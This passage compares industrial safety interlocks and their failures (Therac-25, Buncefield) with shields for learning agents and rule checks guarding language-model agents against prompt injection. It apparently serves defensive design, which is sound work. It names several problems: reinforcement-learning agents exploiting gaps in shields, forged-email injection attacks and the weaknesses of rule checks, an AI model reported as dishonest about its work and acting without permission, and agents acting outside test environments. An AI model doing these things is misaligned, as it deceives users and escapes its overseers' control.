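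The 1987 redesign included such a check, along with a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse. The circuit works regardless of which software error causes the pulse, just as a shield's guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's policy. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that his agency could not be certain it had found every software fault, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

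Leveson and Turner warn against reducing the accidents to one cause, and also blame poor software practice, weak follow-up of complaints and unrealistic risk estimates. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and, without justification, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. Still, the comparison between the two machines is unusually direct, because the same software fault blew fuses on the Therac-20 and killed two patients on the Therac-25. The Therac-20's safe record was evidence that its hardware interlocks worked, and gave AECL no reason to trust the software without them. Some learners adapt to a shield, but an interlock can conceal a fault even in software that, like the Therac-20's, does not learn.

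### Standards for process plants

Refineries and chemical works have formal rules for interlocks. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) contains the main requirements described here. HSE's *Functional safety* lists a second edition. EEMUA (2025), an industry association's guide, covers how to apply the standard.

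The standard separates the control system, which runs the plant, from the safety system, which acts when the plant gets into danger. The safety system includes its own sensors, logic and final devices, such as valves. The two systems may share a sensor only if designers show that the overall risk is acceptable, because one fault could then both create the danger and disable the response. Designers also must not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however good its record.

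Each safety function has a target called a safety integrity level. For functions that rarely have to act, the target is a probability of failure on demand, meaning the probability that the function fails when it is needed. For functions in continuous use, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Failures on demand | Dangerous failures per hour in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
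| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The IEC advises designers to avoid safety integrity level 4 where they can, because it is hard to achieve and maintain. Changing the process or adding other kinds of protection may be better.

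### Why two devices can be little better than one

Suppose a plant's control system creates a hazard once in ten years, and a protective device fails on 1 demand in 100. The expected accident rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ per year},$$

or one accident in 1,000 years. If the plant has two such devices and they fail independently, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 demand in 10,000. That would mean one accident in 100,000 years.

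Now suppose that 10% of each device's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a blocked pipe leading to both sensors. The probability that both fail is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0011,$$

or about 1 in 900. The second device has made the plant about nine times safer instead of a hundred times, with one accident in about 9,000 years. A third device with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause alone still disables all three on 1 demand in 1,000. Reducing the shared portion from 10% to 1% would do far more, bringing the probability for two devices down to about 1 in 5,000.

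The 10% is only illustrative, and the real figure depends on the equipment and the people who maintain it. HSE recommends using different technologies, manufacturers or software to reduce shared failures. It also says designers have to consider links created by shared maintenance procedures and personnel.

### Proof tests, bypasses and false stops

A protective device may sit idle for years, so a failure can go unnoticed until the device is needed. Engineers look for such failures with proof tests. If a device breaks unnoticed once in 50 years on average and technicians test it every year, each failure lasts about six months before a test reveals it, so the device is out of action about 1% of the time. With a test every five years, it is out of action about 5% of the time. HSE advises testing the whole chain from sensor to final device, under the conditions expected in a real emergency if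 that is safe.

Tests and repairs often require a bypass, which temporarily disables the protection. If a plant keeps running with its only device bypassed for one week a year and nothing in its place, the probability of failure rises from 1% to about 2.9%. In the first example, that means an accident every 345 years instead of every 1,000. HSE calls for plants to authorise, record and review every bypass. IEC's rules require a plant that runs while its only device is under repair to have other measures that reduce the risk by at least as much as the device does.

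Protection can also stop the plant when nothing is wrong. Engineers call this a spurious trip, and it costs production. The standard requires designers to state the highest acceptable rate. Suppose each device misses 1 demand in 100 and trips falsely once in ten years, with no shared failures:

| Arrangement | Misses a demand | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 1 in 100 | Once in 10 years |
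| Two devices, either can stop the plant | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 5 years |
| Two devices, both must agree | About 1 in 50 | Only if both trip falsely together |
| Three devices, any two must agree | About 1 in 3,400 | Only if two trip falsely together |

The second arrangement is the safest, but it doubles the number of false stops. The last is somewhat less safe but avoids nearly all false stops. Designers of shields face a similar choice when they set a risk threshold, as in the example of the drone in wind. False stops can also reduce safety by teaching operators to resume without checking, as the Therac-25's pauses did.

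### The fire at Buncefield

The Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, had two protections against overfilling a tank. A gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room, and an independent switch was supposed to stop the inflow if the level got too high. The official account of the causes, COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, describes how both failed on Tank 912 during the night of 10 December 2005:

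- At 18.50, petrol began to flow into the tank.
- At 03.05, the gauge reading stopped rising, although the tank continued to fill. Three alarms depended on the same gauge, so none of them sounded.
- At 05.37, petrol started to spill from vents in the roof. The switch should have closed the inlet valves before this point.
- At 06.01, someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour, and the cloud exploded. More than 250,000 litres had escaped.

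The fire lasted five days and engulfed more than 20 tanks. No one died, but 43 people were injured and about 2,000 had to leave the area, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts the damage at more than $1.6 billion.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, but no one found out why it stuck or recorded the failures in the defects log. The switch had a lever for proof tests, and a padlock was needed to hold the lever in its working position. Without the padlock, the lever could drop after a test and disable the switch. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the installers apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they left it off.

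The same contractor maintained the gauge that stuck and installed the switch that lacked a padlock, and the same site managers failed to follow up problems with either device. A search for shared parts would have missed this organisational link, because the two faults had no physical cause in common. The COMAH Competent Authority adds that each weakness increased reliance on the other device.

The gauge's record also shows that the number of demands can differ greatly from what a designer assumes. The gauge failed 14 times in just over 100 days, or about once a week. If staff caught all but one in 50 of these failures, the switch would have to act about once a year. Even a working switch that failed on 1 demand in 100 would then allow an overflow about once a century, ten times as often as in the first example. With the switch disabled, the first failure that staff missed would cause an overflow.

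After the Buncefield fire, the manufacturer added a pin to stop the lever from dropping. Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes* reports that the board that investigated the disaster called for automatic protection fully independent of the gauge.

### Using the same practices with shields

Independence matters for a shield too, because the water tank's shield and its agent can both misjudge the level if they use the same faulty gauge. A learned shield may share more than a sensor with its agent. In latent shielding, the two share a learned model of the environment, so an error in the model could lead the agent into danger and also keep the shield from intervening. The Seaquest shield of Alshiekh and colleagues was more independent because it didn't rely on the agent's screen images.

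Engineers can proof-test a shield by deliberately proposing unsafe actions and checking that the machine doesn't carry them out. These tests matter more as the policy improves, because an agent that rarely proposes unsafe actions gives the shield little use. They also check things that a formal proof assumes, such as working sensors and actuators. As the padlock shows, a test should end with a check that the protection is back on.

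The third practice is to treat each demand as a warning. IEC requires plants to compare the actual number of demands with the number assumed in the design, and HSE wants protective systems to signal every demand. If someone had investigated the Therac-20's blown fuses, they might have found the fault before it killed anyone. Operators of a shielded agent can likewise record each correction and investigate when the rate rises, since the environment may have changed. This works best after training. An agent that is still exploring proposes unsafe actions all the time, so a single correction reveals little.

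### Where the comparison breaks down

A plant's protective device may act once in several years, while a shield may act several times a second. In the quadrotor tests, random replacement still changed 23% of one PPO agent's actions after training. At ten decisions a second, that is 2.3 corrections a second, so a shield that missed 1 in 100 would let an unsafe action through about every 43 seconds. The level 1 limit for continuous use is less than one such miss in 100,000 hours, which would require the shield to miss no more than about 1 correction in 800 million.

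Many plants also have a safe state that they can reach by closing valves or cutting power, whereas a drone in flight can't make itself safe by switching off its motors.

The biggest difference is that an ordinary plant controller follows a fixed procedure and doesn't search for reward at the edge of the permitted region. A hazard usually arises because something breaks. HSE's guidance, which dates from before modern deep learning, treats a learning system in direct control of a process as novel and calls for a separate assessment of its risks. People can push towards the limits as well. At Buncefield, supervisors under pressure used the alarms to decide when to stop filling, and sometimes let the level rise past them. But a reinforcement-learning agent tries many actions and repeats those that earn the most reward, so it can find gaps in a shield far more systematically than people can.

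Suppose the delivery robot has 100 shortcuts like the original one, each with a 2% risk of collision, and the shield's map omits one of them. If the robot proposes any of the other 99, the shield sends it by the long route, which earns less reward. A controller that proposed shortcuts at random would take the omitted one on 1 trip in 100 and collide once in 5,000 trips. A robot that learns from reward, with no penalty for collisions, will eventually find the omitted shortcut and take it on every trip. It will then collide once in 50 trips, even though the shield still blocks the other 99 shortcuts.

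A safety penalty can make the gap less attractive, but if the designer computes it from the same map as the shield, the missing shortcut carries no penalty either. A penalty for actual collisions doesn't depend on the map, but the robot has to collide before it can learn from the penalty.

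## Rule checks or trained refusal for language-model agents

An interlock sits between a controller and the machine it controls. In a language-model agent, it can sit between the model and the program that carries out the model's actions. A language model is a neural network that produces text, so it can't send an email or move money on its own. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email. An ordinary program carries out the call and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next step. Coding agents run programs in the same way.

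Developers can limit a language-model agent by adding a check between the model and its tools. The check compares each call with written rules and blocks any call that breaks them, which makes it a kind of post-shield. The alternative is to train the model to refuse. Like a safety penalty, this training makes harmful calls less likely, but the model can still produce them.

A harmful instruction can come from the user or from someone else who plants it in text the agent reads. Security researchers call the second case indirect prompt injection. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent can obey it and still deliver the summary, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

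### One rule, step by step

A rule might forbid payment to any account the user has not named. Suppose a user asks an agent to read the landlord's latest email and pay the $900 rent to account 4417. The email is forged and gives a new account number, 9902.

1. **Trigger.** The rule applies whenever the agent proposes a payment. Reading the email doesn't trigger it.
2. **Condition.** The agent proposes to pay $900 to account 9902. The program compares that number with the accounts in the user's request and finds only 4417.
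3. **Verdict.** The program doesn't make the payment.
4. **Message.** Instead of a receipt, the agent gets an explanation that the user has not named account 9902. Progent's standard message also tells the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. The agent can then pay 4417 or ask the user about the email.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) give a similar rule in *AgentSpec*, a language for writing such rules. A bank transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. AgentSpec rules can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have the model reconsider.

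The program never reads the email, so a more persuasive forgery would not change the verdict. But the rule, like the water tank's, covers only what its designers thought to include.

When a rule check blocks an action, the message reporting the block can affect the agent only for the rest of the conversation, because it doesn't change the model's weights. If someone removes the check, the model is as easy to fool as it was before.

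### Rules for code, household robots and cars

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. They wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, and inspected every program that the rules flagged. Their results for the separate categories add up as follows:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Agent ran no code | 328 |
| Agent tried to run a program | 422 |
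| Programs the rules flagged | 333 |
| Flagged programs that the inspectors released as harmless | 58 |
| Flagged programs that stayed blocked | 275 |

The rules missed 89 programs, but 58 of those were in two categories where the agent had not written the flaw it was asked for. In the other categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%.

The 328 cases without code show the extent of the model's own refusals. The model refused all 30 requests to delete sensitive files, but none of the 30 requests for code with predictable cryptography, which the rules flagged every time. Refusal seems to have worked best when the request sounded dangerous. The rules had an advantage because the people who wrote them knew the 25 risks in advance.

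In a second test, a simulated household robot received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. It carried out between 0% and 79% of them without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with rules. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules. A self-driving car with rules passed every run of eight traffic scenarios that had previously led to violations or left it stuck.

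Checking a rule took 2.8 milliseconds on average for the coding agent, whose tasks took about 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot, whose tasks took about 10 seconds. A thousand checks would add less than three seconds. Asking the user or a language model takes much longer.

Writing the rules is harder than checking them. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios. Some were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files that had appeared in the examples. For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, which would mean that nearly all the blocked plans were dangerous but 29% of the dangerous plans got through. Elsewhere it gives 95.6% as the share of dangerous plans stopped, so the true share is unclear.

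### Rules written for each task

A fixed rule can't list every account that future users will name, so Progent has a language model write new rules for each task. The model bases them on the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

The agent may later learn something that should change the rules. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that the current rules *P* allow, and let *P′* be the proposed new rules. Progent applies the update automatically only if

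$$A(P')\subseteq A(P),$$

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones did not. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, makes this comparison. In the rent example, adding a limit of $900 passes. Adding account 9902 doesn't, so it needs approval, even if the forged email has fooled the model that writes the rules.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

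| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| Rules from the user's request, never updated | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Rules updated, every expansion refused automatically | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Rules updated, a careful person reviews them | 0% |

Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have few to approve. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rules cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by people who knew which tools were trustworthy stopped all of these attacks.

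The paper gives no figure for the delay Progent adds, but its design requires extra language-model calls. One call generates the initial rules, another checks after each tool call whether they need an update, and a third may generate the update. A task with five tool calls would need 6 to 11 extra model calls, which probably take far longer than AgentSpec's few milliseconds.

### Models trained to resist the same attacks

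Shi and colleagues also ran the AgentDojo attacks on two models that were already hard to fool. Claude Sonnet 4 is a general model from Anthropic, and Meta-SecAlign-70B was fine-tuned to resist prompt injection.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without rules | With Progent | Share of successful attacks that the rules removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% | 93% |
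| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% | 94% |

GPT-4o with rules was safer than either resistant model without them, but combining a resistant model with rules gave the best results. The two protections don't seem to fail independently. With GPT-4o, the rules let through about 2.5% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If they did the same for Claude Sonnet 4, its attack success rate with rules would be 0.068 × 0.025, or about 0.17%, a third of the measured 0.5%. The model and the rules may both miss attacks that closely resemble the user's task, but the rates are so low that chance could also explain the difference.

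Small success rates still matter when an attacker can try repeatedly. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 51% with a success rate of 6.8% per attempt, and 5% with a rate of 0.5%.

These models all date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't show how well the models of late 2026 resist such attacks. Newer models aren't always better behaved. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained why the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Compared with its predecessor, the model was more often dishonest about what it had done, and it would go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. A written rule gives the same result for the same call whichever model proposes it, but developers have to retest trained restraint for every version.

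### Which guarantees are formal

The results above mix two kinds of evidence. Some follow from how the checking program works, and others are success rates on particular tests.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A call that the rules forbid doesn't run | Formal | Every tool call goes through the check, and the program has no errors |
| The set of allowed calls never grows without approval | Formal, with a proof | Whoever approves expansions makes good decisions |
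| Rules cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% | Measured | The attacks resemble those in AgentDojo |
| A trained model resists all but 6.8% of attacks | Measured | The same, and the model stays the same |

Neither formal result proves that the permitted calls are harmless. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on the rules being correct and complete, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them.

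The proven guarantee against unapproved expansions also doesn't explain the low attack success rate in the main AgentDojo test, where Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The low rate came from how well the language model wrote the rules. Attacks aimed at the rule-writing model raised the rate only slightly, which is encouraging but is a measured result rather than a guarantee.

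Progent also assumes that the user means no harm. If a user asks for something dangerous, the rules written for that task will probably permit it. Organisations can add fixed rules that no task can override, but otherwise the agent depends on trained refusal.

### Checking where the data came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced another design, called CaMeL, which is unrelated to the action-masking method CAMEL. CaMeL derives the whole sequence of steps from the user's trusted request, so text that the agent reads later can't add a step. It also labels each piece of data with its source and, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), checks these labels at every tool call.

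In the rent example, the plan is to read the email and then pay. The number 9902 is labeled "from an email", so it is rejected by a rule that accepts account numbers only from the user. The rule still rejects the number if the agent first copies it into a note, because the label is copied too.

The same rule causes trouble when the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, because the account number comes from a document someone else wrote. The system must then either block a legitimate payment or ask the user to confirm it. Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes and requires changes to the agent's internal design, while Progent can be added to an existing agent.

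CaMeL's guarantee is also limited because the system writes its plans in a restricted version of the programming language Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features inherited from Python make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

### What written rules miss

If the agent pays $900 to account 4417 three times instead of once, each payment satisfies the rule, but the user loses $1,800. AgentSpec's conditions can use the agent's earlier actions, so a rule could add up the payments. Progent's conditions cover only the current call, although an update could withdraw permission after the first payment. With either system, a person or model has to anticipate the problem.

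Other combinations are harder to anticipate. An agent may be allowed to read a customer list, save a summary and email a colleague, yet the three calls together can send private data to someone who shouldn't have it. Labels on the data help prevent this, unlike rules that only check recipients. The tank's shield avoided this problem by working backwards from every violation through a model of the water level. No one has a comparable model of email, banks and the people who use them, so a rule check can't calculate which harmless-looking calls lead to a violation.

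An agent can cause harm without making a forbidden tool call. If an attacker's text persuades it to book one hotel instead of another, the agent is still making a booking, as the user asked. Progent doesn't cover such attacks, and Shi and colleagues removed two of them from AgentDojo before testing. Progent also doesn't cover false or harmful statements in the agent's replies, because a reply isn't a tool call.

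Rules that use words such as "deceptive" are also hard to check automatically. A program can compare two account numbers, but a message can mislead by leaving something out, and whether it does depends on what the reader already believes. Even a simple claim such as "I have paid the rent" is hard to check, because a checker has to interpret the sentence before comparing it with the payment log.

Rule writers can deal with a vague term in two ways. They can replace it with something a program can test, but the resulting rule often forbids too much. When o1 had to turn "do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a rule, it banned all pouring, including watering plants. Rule writers can also ask another language model to judge each case. The judge may understand a term like "deceptive" well enough to be useful, but its reliability can only be measured, not guaranteed, as with trained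 refusal. Judging can be unreliable even for a narrower question. On AgentDojo, three programs trained to detect planted instructions produced many false positives and false negatives.

### How developers combine the two in 2026

Developers use both rules and training. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of practice, lists data filtering and further training at the model level, and monitoring and access control at the deployment level. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that Nvidia released an open-source platform in September with controls and security layers for agents.

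The most detailed statements come from OpenAI, which tightened its safeguards after AI agents acted outside their test environments in 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those in aviation and nuclear power.

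OpenAI's guidelines combine learned and external protection. According to The Indian Express, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks, and should penalise attempts to do so. They should also strengthen the sandboxes (isolated environments) in which models run, and monitor what the models do. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* adds that training must pause automatically if no one responds to a priority alert in time. A colleague has to write a report arguing against each safety case, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to models already in use.

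OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also covers deployment. It says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment, a model's trained tendency to act as intended, to prevent harm. OpenAI therefore relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and it considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain wider access. This progression resembles the fading shield in the grid tasks, which gave the agent more freedom as it learned, except that OpenAI keeps external controls after release.

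*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes one such control, a service called Control Room that runs outside the model and decides whether each research job may keep using it. Jobs in which models act as agents must be linked to an approved safety case. If Control Room fails, it denies every request, unlike the tank's shield, which allowed everything once its model proved wrong. A decision to stop a job may not take effect for up to 35 seconds. AgentSpec's coding agent needed about 25 seconds for an average task, so an agent that fast could finish a task before it was stopped. A rule check at the tool call acts before each step, but it can only prevent harms that someone has written a rule for.

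Monitoring covers more kinds of harm but requires more computation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system inspects activity inside the model at every word fragment the model generates, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that examine the whole sequence of actions. This lets the system look for harm spread over several calls, which a check on single calls would miss. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.
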